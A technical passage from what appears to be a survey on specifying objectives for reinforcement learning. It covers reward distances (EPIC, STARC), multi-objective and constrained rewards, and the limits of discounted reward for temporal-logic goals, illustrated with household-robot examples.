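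The phrase "almost the same ordering" is also unclear. If we count the pairs of policies that two objectives rank differently, a swap between two nearly equal policies counts as much as a swap between the best and the worst. A better measure weights each disagreement by the difference in J between the two policies.

### One translation for many environments

The map of seventeen formats rests on the claim that some specification works for each environment, which is much weaker than the claim that a single specification works in every environment. Alur and colleagues let the translation depend on the states, actions, starting state and formula, but not on the transition probabilities. Every policy that is optimal for the resulting specification must also be optimal for the formula, whatever those probabilities are. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) keeps this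 requirement because a learner generally doesn't know the probabilities.

The difference matters even for a simple wish like "eventually reach the office". Suppose a robot can either take a shortcut, which has a 10% chance of getting it there and otherwise leaves it stuck permanently, or wait for a lift, which has a 1% chance of arriving at each step. The lift always arrives eventually, so the formula gives waiting a value of 1 and the shortcut a value of 0.1.

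If we replace the formula with a discounted reward of 1 for arriving and use a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.1 and the lift about 0.083. The robot therefore takes the shortcut, with a regret of 0.9. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes the lift worth about 0.50, so the robot waits for it. But if the lift has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming at each step, it is worth less than 0.01 even at 0.99, and the robot takes the shortcut again. Although each lift has a discount factor that works, no single one works for all lifts.

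Alur and colleagues prove that this failure is general. For any discounted reward a designer chooses in advance, even one that depends on the entire history, there are transition probabilities under which a policy less likely to reach the goal scores higher than one more likely to reach it.

An even stricter requirement is that the specification use only labels such as "coffee" or "vase broken", so that it also applies in environments with different states. The household owner wants something like this, because they shouldn't have to rewrite a preference about coffee when the furniture moves.

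### Distances between reward functions

Within the format of Markov rewards, researchers have built distances that predict regret. Treating each reward function as a list of numbers and taking the straight-line distance between the lists doesn't work, even in the one-door house. The shaped rewording from earlier is about 2.7 away from the original, yet both rank all policies the same way. If we divide all the original rewards by 100, the result and its negative are only 0.02 apart, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

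Another method is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and doesn't show whether bad behavior comes from the reward or from the training. It can also miss errors. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but puts C above B. A robot trained on that reward goes to A, as the user wants, and the error doesn't show until A becomes unreachable and the robot goes to C instead of B.

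Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares rewards without training anything. It first removes potential-based shaping, by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If shaping has raised the potential of the next state s′, for example, the first term in the brackets falls by the same amount and cancels the change.

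In the one-door house, with all rooms and actions equally likely, the original reward becomes −0.365 for staying in the kitchen, 0.365 for going to the study, 0.065 for waiting there and −0.065 for going back. The reworded reward becomes the same four numbers. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted lists and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the rewards' scale. Two different rewards can be at distance 0, so EPIC is a pseudometric rather than a true metric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this property ideal for recognising rewards that differ only in their numbers.

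EPIC doesn't use transition probabilities, so its regret bound holds even in untested environments, but the bound is loose. For the reward that overvalues waiting, the EPIC distance is 0.15 and the regret bound exceeds 100, in a house where no policy's regret can exceed 5.26. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the practical objection that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate.

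### Tying the distance to one environment

Skalse and colleagues let their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances depend on the environment to get stronger guarantees. If the kitchen door sticks half the time, a reward of 1 for getting through and 0 for failing ranks policies the same way as a reward of 0.5 for each attempt, because only the average over outcomes affects the expected return. STARC treats these two rewards as equivalent, but EPIC does not. EPIC's distinction is useful if someone might fix the door, but irrelevant if the owner cares only about this house as it is.

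A STARC distance has three steps:

1. Replace each reward by a standard version without shaping or differences of the sticking-door kind. One way is to fix any policy, compute its value V(s) from each state, and use the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

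If the fixed policy in the one-door house presses its buttons at random, step 1 gives the same four numbers as EPIC. The two methods differ only when outcomes are random or when a reward assigns values to impossible transitions.

STARC distances are 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also bound regret from above. Suppose J and K are the values under two rewards at distance d, and K(p) is at least K(q). Then

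J(q) − J(p) ≤ U × (best J − worst J) × d,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen distance but not on the rewards. The bound covers any switch from q to p that doesn't lower K, so it applies to partial optimisation as well as to optimal policies. There is a matching lower bound: at distance d, some such switch loses at least a fixed multiple of d, again as a share of the range. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

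Geometry explains why both bounds are possible. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward defines a direction in which value increases. The loss from optimizing the wrong reward grows with the angle between its direction and the right one, after both are projected onto the subspace parallel to the solid. STARC distances essentially measure this angle. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version scaled so that 0 means the same ordering of policies and 1 means the opposite ordering. The paper places unrelated rewards near 0.5, though its formula gives about 0.71 for two directions at right angles.

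Worst-case regret over all switches is not the same as regret at the optimum. Two ways of getting the reward for waiting wrong in the one-door house show the difference:

| Reward for waiting | Distance from the original | Regret of the optimal policy | Loss from a switch that looks like an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 instead of 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.66 | never more than 1.8 |
| 0 instead of 0.4 | 0.42 | 0 | can reach 3.5 |

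The more distant reward has the right optimal policy, and the closer one does not. But the more distant reward gives nothing for waiting, so under it a robot that delivers once and then waits has a return of only 1. A robot that leaves the kitchen with a 12% chance at each step, and returns from the study at once, has a return of 1.08. Training could therefore move from the first robot, whose true return is 4.6, to the second, whose true return is 1.08. STARC is the right measure for someone who might stop training early, but it is too strict for someone who is sure to reach the optimum.

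Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring the distance between two rewards, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between the measured distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Changing how STARC measures size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873.

Distances between rewards are harder to measure in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the researchers had to estimate them from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, which should have been at 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates ranked the test rewards correctly, but an error of 0.90 is too large to certify that a learned reward is safe to optimise.

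### From rewards to other formats

EPIC and STARC compare rewards with the same discount factor on the same transitions, but temporal-logic formulas and strict priority orderings have no list of rewards to adjust. Any two specifications J and K that give each policy a number can still be compared through those numbers. One candidate measure is the largest gap between J(π) and aK(π) + b over all policies, with a > 0 and b chosen to make that gap as small as possible, divided by the range of J. The 2e bound also applies here, so optimising K loses at most twice this measure as a share of J's range.

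To compare whole formats, one would find the K in the poorer format that best approximates each J in the richer format, and then take the J whose best approximation is least accurate. Strict priorities would need separate treatment, because in general no single number per policy can represent them.

But this measure gives no useful guarantee for temporal logic and Markov reward. The formula "never leave the kitchen" has value 1 for a robot that always stays and 0 for one that has any positive chance of leaving at each step. Discounted return changes smoothly as that chance shrinks to zero, so every Markov reward misses one of the two values by at least about 0.5, and the bound then allows a loss of 1, the largest possible. Yet a policy that is optimal for the compliance reward has zero regret under the formula. A suitable measure for this pair of formats would need to be less strict than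 matching the values of all policies but stricter than comparing only optimal ones.

A more informative claim specifies the loss it allows, what the designer knows, and which environments it covers. In the lift example, suppose the designer knows only that the lift has at least a 1% chance of arriving at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9995, waiting for the lift is worth at least 0.95, so the robot takes the shortcut only if the shortcut's chance of success is at least that high. A single discounted reward therefore keeps the robot's chance of eventually reaching the office within 0.05 of the best possible, for every such lift and every shortcut.

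## Several objectives replaced by one reward

The single discounted reward for the lift came with a guarantee. Skalse asked whether every multi-objective specification likewise has a single reward whose maximisation keeps regret within some bound. Skalse and Abate (2024) raise the same question in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, after proving exactly when one reward reproduces a multi-objective ranking without error. The answer depends on how the specification combines its objectives. The loss can be as small as the designer likes under a strict priority order, but a single reward can lose everything under the rule "do as well as possible on the worst-off objective".

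### Only weighted sums keep the whole ordering

Suppose several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ share a discount factor, and a policy's expected returns under them are J₁, …, Jₖ. The policy's expected return under the single reward w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ is then w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ. So if the owner ranks policies by a weighted sum of their expected returns, a single reward with the same weights gives the same ranking.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward produces the same policy ordering as a multi-objective specification, then some weighted sum of the original rewards produces it too. If two policies have equal returns on all k objectives, the specification ranks them equally, so the single reward must also give them equal returns. All these returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures of all policies fill a solid region. A linear function on such a region that stays the same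 whenever k other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of them. The theorem extends a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi on combining different people's utilities.

The shared discount factor matters. Suppose that at each step a robot can earn either 1 point on an objective with discount factor 0.9 or 2 points on an objective with discount factor 0.5, and the owner adds the two returns. The 2 points are worth more at first, but by the third step they are worth 0.5 and the single point is worth 0.81. The robot should switch from the second objective to the first after two steps, which no stationary policy can do if the state never changes. Skalse and Abate credit the general observation to Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022).

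A coin toss can show that a rule for combining objectives is not a weighted sum of them. Suppose a robot waters either a fern or a cactus at each step, and its owner cares about whichever plant gets less water. Watering only the fern and watering only the cactus are equally bad. Under a weighted sum, tossing a coin at each step would be equally bad too, but the owner much prefers the coin toss.

A single reward also can't express strict priorities among objectives, for a different reason. If a reward never reverses the first objective's ranking of policies, it must produce exactly the same ranking, including ties that the second objective should break.

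### Regret in a known environment

Most owners don't need the whole ordering to be right. For regret, it matters that every Markov reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, because this means no reward can guarantee more than the best deterministic policy achieves. A designer who knows the environment can guarantee that amount by using the compliance reward for that policy. The smallest regret a reward can guarantee is therefore the gap between the best stationary policy and the best deterministic one.

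| Rule for combining objectives | When one reward ranks all policies correctly | Smallest regret in a known environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Always | 0 |
| Strict priority | Only if the lower priorities never matter | 0 |
| Maximise the worst-off objective | Only if the same objective is always worst off | Can be the full range |
| Count the thresholds reached | Only if all policies reach the same thresholds | Can be all thresholds but one |
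| Maximise one objective under a cap on another | Only if the cap never matters or the two objectives agree | One delivery out of four in the earlier vase example |

The zero for a weighted sum requires no knowledge of the environment, but the zero for a strict priority does.

### Putting one objective first

A strict priority has a simpler stand-in. Let R₁ be the reward for the first priority and R₂ the reward for the second, and let q be a best policy under the priority order. The engineer trains the robot on R₁ + d·R₂, where d is a small positive number. If p is optimal for this reward, then

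J₁(p) + d·J₂(p) ≥ J₁(q) + d·J₂(q).

Rearranging gives

J₁(q) − J₁(p) ≤ d·(J₂(p) − J₂(q)) ≤ d × (best J₂ − worst J₂).

The loss on the first objective is therefore at most d times the range of the second. Since q is best on J₁, the left side can't be negative, so J₂(p) is at least J₂(q) and there is no loss on the second objective.

Suppose J₁ is the chance that the vase survives the day and J₂ is the expected number of coffee deliveries, from 0 to 10. With d = 0.001, the robot accepts at most an extra 1 in 100 chance of breaking the vase. This bound doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the same reward works in any house where the robot makes at most 10 deliveries a day.

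In a particular house, a small enough d eliminates the loss. Suppose the long route allows three deliveries with no risk, while the short route allows five with a 2% risk. The robot prefers the short route only if 2d exceeds 0.02, so it makes the same choice as the owner for any d below 0.01. If the risk on the short route is 0.1%, d has to be below 0.0005. No positive d is small enough to eliminate the loss in every house, although the bound holds in all of them.

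If d is very small, stopping training early can leave a policy far short on the second objective. A policy whose score is within δ of the best can fall short of q on that objective by as much as δ/d. With d = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall can be ten deliveries, so the robot might keep the vase safe and bring no coffee.

Language-model developers use the same kind of sum. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the reward for search agents, which look up information before answering, is an answer score plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding evidence. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a fully correct answer outranks a fully wrong one. By the bound above, the policy that maximizes this reward has an average answer score at most 0.25 below the highest achievable. The progress score also breaks ties between attempts with the same answer score, as a second priority should. But it can rank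 an attempt above one whose answer score is higher by less than 0.25, which a strict priority would not allow.

### How strict is the priority?

Whether a small loss on the first objective is acceptable depends on what the owner means by "first". *Beyond Scalar Rewards* includes an axiom called Safety First for owners who mean it literally. The axiom singles out an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan.

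The paper combines this axiom with completeness, transitivity and independence, and requires continuity only among safe outcomes. Representing the resulting preferences takes exactly two numbers. The first is the probability of staying safe. The second is the expected value from runs that stay safe, and it is used only to break ties in the first. If the vase breaks at the end of the day, the morning's deliveries add nothing to the second number, whereas an ordinary sum of delivery rewards would still include them.

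Strict priorities are also easier to optimise than caps in one respect. With strict priorities and all discount factors below 1, a finite environment always has a stationary, deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. With a cap, the best policy may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy can change with the starting state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* attributes the difference to independence, which strict priorities satisfy but caps violate.

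The paper concedes that objectives nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon, and that a simpler scalar reward may suffice in a known, fixed environment. An owner who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk for enough coffee doesn't have a strict priority, and a suitable d may describe that owner's wishes better than the axiom does.

### When the worst-off objective counts

Now suppose the robot chooses one of k plants to water at each step, and the state never changes. Each plant has its own objective, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot waters that plant. If we multiply each return by 1 minus the discount factor, it becomes that plant's share of the discounted watering, so the k returns add up to 1.

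A stationary policy waters plant i with a fixed probability pᵢ, which is also the plant's return. The k probabilities add up to 1, so the worst-off plant's return is at most 1/k, and an even split achieves this.

A single reward assigns a number to watering each plant. Always watering the plant with the highest number is optimal, and every other plant gets nothing. That policy has a value of 0, so its regret is 1/k, the largest possible. If the numbers are equal, the even split is optimal, but so is every other policy, including watering only the fern. For stationary policies, no Markov reward gives a useful bound, so the answer to Skalse's question is no for this rule.

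### Paying for variety

One fix is to add a bonus proportional to the entropy of the robot's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly the robot spreads its choices. If watering any plant earns the same reward, the even split is then the only optimum, and the regret is 0.

The even split is right only because the plants are interchangeable. Suppose a fern absorbs all the water the robot gives it, but a cactus absorbs only half. The robot should water the fern a third of the time, so that each plant absorbs a third of the total water. With equal rewards and an entropy bonus, the robot splits its time evenly, and the cactus absorbs only a quarter.

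Weighting the objectives corrects this. With the bonus multiplied by 0.1, the right weights are about 0.287 for the fern and 0.713 for the cactus, so watering the fern earns 0.287 and watering the cactus earns 0.356. By the exponential formula for regularised rewards, the robot then chooses the cactus exactly twice as often as the fern, because the gap between the two rewards is 0.069.

This works because the bonus gives each weighting a single best policy, which changes gradually as weight moves from one objective to another, so some weighting gives the right mix. Without the bonus, the robot switches abruptly from one plant to the other as the weights change.

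The designer still has to find the weights, and they must be more precise when the bonus is smaller. If the fern's weight is 0.05 too high, the cactus receives 0.24 when the bonus multiplier is 0.1, but almost nothing when the multiplier is 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler penalty in language-model training also keeps the best policy from putting all its probability on one response.

### Remembering which plant came last

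Memory can fix the problem without randomness. For example, a reward machine can track which of two plants the robot watered last and give it a reward of 1 for watering the other.

If the memory starts at "cactus", the optimal policy waters the fern first and then alternates. At a discount factor of 0.9, the fern's share is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.526, and the cactus's is 0.9/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.474. The best possible value for the worst-off plant is 0.5, so the regret is about 0.026. The fern gets a larger share only because it is watered first, and the regret falls to about 0.0025 at a discount factor of 0.99.

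A longer memory does better. If the robot is rewarded for repeating the sequence fern, cactus, cactus, fern, the regret at 0.9 is only about 0.003. The robot also shares the water this way in every run, whereas a robot that tosses coins can by chance neglect one plant for a while.

### A sequence of rewards

A designer can also change the reward during training. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies objectives that minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state. A function is convex if its value for a mixture of two behaviours is never higher than the weighted average of its values for each. The rule for the worst-off plant is one such objective, as are caps on average risk and imitation of an expert's pattern of visits.

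Another example is pure exploration, in which a robot should spread its time as evenly as possible over the states. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues gave a method for this in 2019. Zahavy and colleagues use exploration to prove that some convex objectives have no equivalent fixed reward, because sometimes only a random policy spreads visits evenly enough across the states.

Their solution is a game between one algorithm that sets rewards and another that maximises them:

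1. Average the occupancy measures of all the policies trained so far.
2. Reward each action in each state according to how much the cost would fall if the robot took it slightly more often.
3. Train a policy on that reward with a standard algorithm.
4. After K rounds, mix the K policies in equal parts.

The error shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √K. For two interchangeable plants, each round rewards watering whichever plant has received less water so far, so the rounds alternate between "always water the fern" and "always water the cactus". After 101 rounds, the mixture gives the worse-off plant a share of 50/101, or about 0.495.

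If the robot picks one of the 101 policies at the start of each day and follows it all day, the plants' shares of water are nearly even on average, but on any given day one plant gets none. The robot can avoid this by computing the mixture's occupancy measure and, at every step, choosing each action with probability proportional to how often the mixture takes it in the current state. These frequencies are difficult to estimate when there are many states.

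*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) reduces this difficulty for environments whose transition probabilities have a known kind of linear structure. Its method also derives a new reward from the current policy's occupancy measure and returns a mixture. The version that reuses old data needs a number of runs roughly proportional to 1/ε² to bring the error down to ε plus a term that depends on the class of policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same dependence on ε under comparable assumptions, so changing the reward need not make learning much slower.

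Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, apply a similar idea to language models. They set a target, such as a minimum score on every objective, and measure how far the model's average scores are from it. The direction from those averages to the nearest point in the target gives the weights for the next round, so each round only optimises a weighted sum of the objectives.

In tests on Llama 2 7B, using a rule that favours balanced scores and with harmlessness and helpfulness given equal importance, seven rounds of the method reduced the distance from the target to 0.015. Two methods with a fixed weighting ended at 0.078 and 0.103, and training directly on the non-linear combination ended at 1.314. The gains were smaller for harmlessness and humour, and in one case a fixed weighting was slightly better. The comparison favours the method because it is designed to minimise distance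 from the target, the same measure used to compare the results.

### Why a fixed penalty can fail

Engineers often replace a cap with a penalty. In the earlier example with a 10% cap on breaking the vase, the robot chooses the forbidden plan if the penalty for a broken vase is smaller than the reward for 10 deliveries, and the safe plan if it is larger. No penalty makes the permitted mixture of the two plans the robot's single best choice.

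*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner example. A robot monitors two regions and has a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it always chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which is optimal.

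Now suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. There are four cases:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions.
- If at least one weight is above 1, it can do best by staying in a region with the highest weight forever.
- If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, it never needs to visit the region with the lower weight.
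- If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same.

The right policy is optimal only in the last case, and even then the robot has no reason to prefer it. Adjusting the weights automatically doesn't solve this. At the ideal weights, the best penalised value equals the best value under the constraints, so there is no duality gap, but the two problems can still have different sets of optimal policies.

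Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the weights to the robot's state. A region's weight rises while the robot neglects that region and falls while the robot exceeds the requirement, so the weight tracks the accumulated shortfall. Training covers many possible weights, and the robot keeps updating them after training ends. Under fairly standard assumptions, every run meets the requirements in the long-run average with probability 1, and the main objective is near its best possible value.

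In the three-place example, the robot switched between staying in a region and leaving it, and neither behaviour alone was correct. Averaged over time, it spent exactly a third of its steps in the first region. In a larger test, the requirements for four regions were 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, and all 100 runs met them.

Later work still puts the constraint in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), contrasts its method with an earlier one that gives a reward of minus infinity once the robot has broken the constraint, so that the robot complies in practically every run. The new method uses a bounded reward based on changes in a potential. These changes cancel from step to step, as in potential-based shaping, which makes it possible to bound both regret and violations.

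### Is scalar reward enough?

These results bear on a dispute that began in 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward could give rise to the abilities associated with intelligence. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases and preferred maximising cumulative reward as the more general method. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a single number is a poor foundation for general intelligence, partly for safety reasons.

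Silver and colleagues are right about weighted combinations, but Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a fixed Markov reward can't reproduce the ordering of any other combination, so Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger case on this narrow question. The plant example also shows that the difference can affect what the robot does, not just how it ranks policies that nobody will use.

The case for scalar reward is much stronger if the designer can also change the state or the reward. Adding one bit of memory brings the two-plant problem within 0.026 of the best value, and Zahavy and colleagues, who include Singh, solve convex problems by changing the reward each round and running a standard reward-maximising algorithm on it. But the choice of what to remember or reward next has to be made outside that algorithm, using the separate objectives. The results therefore support scalar reward much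 more as a tool for optimisation than as a complete statement of what people want. They don't settle the broader disagreement about how intelligence arises.

### Learning several objectives from comparisons

Designers may not have separate rewards to combine. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) try to learn these rewards from people's comparisons. A person can prefer either of two recordings, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. Developers commonly discard pairs that a person can't choose between, but here "incomparable" means that each recording is better on a different objective.

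The model gives each of the four answers a score and makes the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The score for preferring recording A is half the sum of A's point leads over recording B on each objective, where a lead is negative if A is worse. The score for preferring B is the negative of that. The score for "equally good" is a constant, and the score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of the leads. With two objectives and one reasonable choice of constants, the person prefers A 66% of the time when A is 2 points better on both, and answers "incomparable" 78% of the time when A is 2 points better on one and 2 points worse on the other.

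Fitting such a model is harder than fitting a Bradley–Terry model. "Incomparable" has to be likely at both (2, −2) and (−2, 2), but "equally good" has to be the most likely answer midway between them, at (0, 0). Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model with suitable limiting behaviour can have a convex training loss. A training algorithm can therefore get stuck at a solution that isn't the best, and their bound on the resulting error grows as people answer "incomparable" more often.

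Even unlimited data leave some ambiguity about the objectives. Their sum is always recoverable, so the ambiguity doesn't affect learning a policy that is best for an equally weighted sum. With two objectives, the data don't show which is which, or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. The method also assumes that the designer knows how many objectives there are.

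With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned scores is also best for some weighting of the true ones. This guarantee doesn't extend to other ways of combining the scores. A rule that puts the vase before the coffee requires someone to identify which learned score concerns the vase. A rule that maximizes the worst-off objective can fail even when the scores are labeled correctly. Suppose policy A has true values of 7 and 2, while policy B has 3 and 3. If the learned scores reflect only half the true conflict between the objectives, A appears to have values of 5.75 and 3.25, and B still has 3 and 3. The rule then selects A, although A's lower true value is 2 and B's is 3.

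## Endless-horizon wishes replaced by discounted reward

Even a wish with a single objective can defeat discounted reward if it concerns everything that will ever happen. "Never enter the fire" forbids a fire in ten years' time as strictly as one in the next minute, but discounting makes the later fire count for almost nothing. Linear temporal logic can state such wishes exactly. Three examples are:

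- "eventually goal": the robot reaches the goal at some point
- "always not fire": the robot never enters the fire
- "eventually always not button": from some point on the robot leaves the button alone, so it presses it only finitely often

An observer can confirm "eventually goal" as soon as the robot reaches the goal but can never rule it out, because the robot might still arrive later. The observer can rule out the fire wish after one step into the fire but can never confirm it, because the robot might still step in later. No finite observation can confirm or rule out the button wish. Standard test problems have the same forms. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, express balancing a pole as "always up" and swinging up a pendulum as "eventually always up".

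### Values that jump

Suppose the robot stands beside the goal and steps onto it with probability p at each step. The value of "eventually goal" is 0 if p is 0, because the robot never arrives, and 1 for any other p, because it arrives sooner or later. If the robot instead gets a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99, the value is p/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)), which rises gradually with p.

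| Chance of stepping onto the goal | Value of "eventually goal" | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value of the button wish jumps in the opposite direction, as it did for "never leave the kitchen". It drops from 1 to 0 once the robot has any fixed chance of pressing the button at each step, because the robot will then press it infinitely often.

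Discounted return cannot jump like this. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries less than 0.005% of the total weight, and a small enough change of policy hardly affects those first 1,000 steps. So no discounted Markov reward captures the button wish exactly. The formula ranks all policies that press with a fixed positive chance equally, so the reward would have to give them all the same return. As that chance shrinks to zero, their return approaches that of the robot that never presses, so that robot would have to get the same return too, but the formula ranks it higher.

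Formulas are also limited because they score any single run 0 or 1. If three routes reach the goal for certain in 1, 5 and 50 steps, "goal within ten steps" separates the longest from the other two, but no formula gives each route a different value. A discounted reward of 1 on arrival gives them values of 1, 0.96 and 0.61.

Grading the truth of a formula removes this limit. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives each formula a value between 0 and 1 on a finite run. "And" takes the lower of its two values, "always" takes the lowest along the run, and "eventually" takes the highest. A robot that gets close to the goal can therefore score higher than one that never sets out. In the paper's experiments, graded rewards did at least as well as true-or-false ones on a graded measure of task completion.

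### A safe route and a risky one

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. The safe route always reaches the goal in 100 steps. The risky route reaches it in one step with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the robot permanently stuck. Under "eventually goal", the safe route is worth 1 and the risky route is worth 0.4.

With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.99 to the power 99, or about 0.37. The risky route is still worth 0.4, because a reward on the first step is not discounted. So the robot takes the risky route, and its chance of success falls from 1 to 0.4.

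A reversed version of this example applies to the fire wish. One path is certain to lead into the fire after 1,000 steps. Another has a 40% chance of fire on the first step and is safe forever after that. If entering the fire carries a penalty of 1, the discounted penalty for the certain fire is only 0.00004. The robot therefore takes the first path, and its chance of staying safe forever falls from 0.6 to 0.

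Raising the discount factor above 0.4 to the power 1/99, or about 0.9908, corrects the choice between the routes, because the safe route then has the higher value. At a discount factor of 0.995, for instance, the safe route is worth 0.61.

The same fix works for reaching a goal in any known environment. Reaching the goal after t steps earns a discounted reward of γ^(t − 1), which is at most (1 − γ)(t − 1) below 1. Let T be the average number of steps the best policy takes before it either reaches the goal or loses all chance of reaching it. That policy's discounted value is then at most (1 − γ)T below its success probability. No policy's discounted value exceeds its success probability, so the policy that maximises the discounted reward has a success probability at most (1 − γ)T below the best policy's. If T = 100 and γ = 0.9999, the loss is at most 0.01.

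In a finite environment, the loss also vanishes once (1 − γ)T is smaller than the gap between the highest and next-highest success probabilities among deterministic stationary policies. This gap exists because there are only finitely many such policies.

But T depends on the environment, so, as with the lift, no single discount factor works for every safe route. The discount factor has to exceed 0.99908 for a route that takes 1,000 steps, and 0.99991 for one that takes 10,000.

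### No reward works for all probabilities

No discounted reward meets the requirement of Alur and colleagues that a translation stay valid for all transition probabilities, so designing a better reward does not help. Their proof uses an environment much like the two routes. From the start, one action leads to the goal and the other to a waiting room. If the first action always reaches the goal and the waiting room has no exit, only the first action succeeds, so a valid reward must give it the higher return by some margin.

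Suppose the first action occasionally ends in a dead end, and the waiting room has a tiny chance at each step of leading to the goal. Waiting is then certain to reach the goal eventually, so it is the better choice under the formula. But the expected rewards from waiting are almost the same as before for thousands of steps, and discounting makes later rewards negligible, so the first action still has the higher return.

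A variation on this environment shows how large the loss can be. Let the first action reach the goal with probability 0.5, and suppose the designer must fix a discounted reward without knowing whether the waiting room ever opens. There are two possibilities:

- With the exit closed, the reward favours the first action. A small enough chance of opening does not change that, so the robot settles for a 50% chance when waiting would have succeeded for certain.
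- With the exit closed, the reward favours waiting or leaves a tie. The robot may then wait forever and give up a 50% chance of success.

The loss is 0.5 in both cases. No discounted reward chosen in advance can guarantee less than that for every set of transition probabilities.

### Turning a formula into rewards

Wishes about events that must keep recurring need more than a reward on arrival. Researchers usually start by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run one step at a time. Some of its transitions are marked, and it accepts the run if marked transitions occur infinitely often. These automata cover the ω-regular languages. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that this class strictly generalises temporal logic. For the button wish, the automaton has to include a guess that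 the robot has pressed the button for the last time. The robot makes this guess itself, as an extra action at some point in the run. From then on, every step without a press is a marked transition, and another press rules out acceptance.

An obvious reward, 1 for every marked transition, favours policies that trigger them more often, but frequency doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied. Hahn, Perez and colleagues compare two policies in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The first is certain to trigger a marked transition every ten steps, while the second has a 50% chance of triggering one at every step and a 50% chance of never triggering any. Their long-run average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5, so the reward favours the second policy even though it fails half the time.

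They also find a flaw in an earlier method, which used a separate reward for each way of satisfying the formula. In their example, a robot must settle permanently in either of two safe cells without ever entering a bad one. Its "go" action takes it from the start to one of the safe cells, so going once and then resting always succeeds. But a reward for one particular safe cell makes the robot leave the other and try again, at the risk of entering the bad cell. If "go" is equally likely to move the robot in either direction, it succeeds only two-thirds of the time.

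Hahn and colleagues' own scheme adds a sink, a state the run never leaves. Each marked transition sends the run to the sink with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the robot earns reward only there. A run with infinitely many marked transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, however rare they are. A run with k marked transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ).

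The scheme therefore overestimates a policy's chance of satisfying the formula by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of marked transitions before the run settles into a set of states it never leaves. If f is at most 50 for every policy, setting ζ to 0.999 limits the loss to 0.05. As with the discount factor, a ζ close enough to 1 removes the loss entirely in a given environment, but the designer needs to know f to choose ζ.

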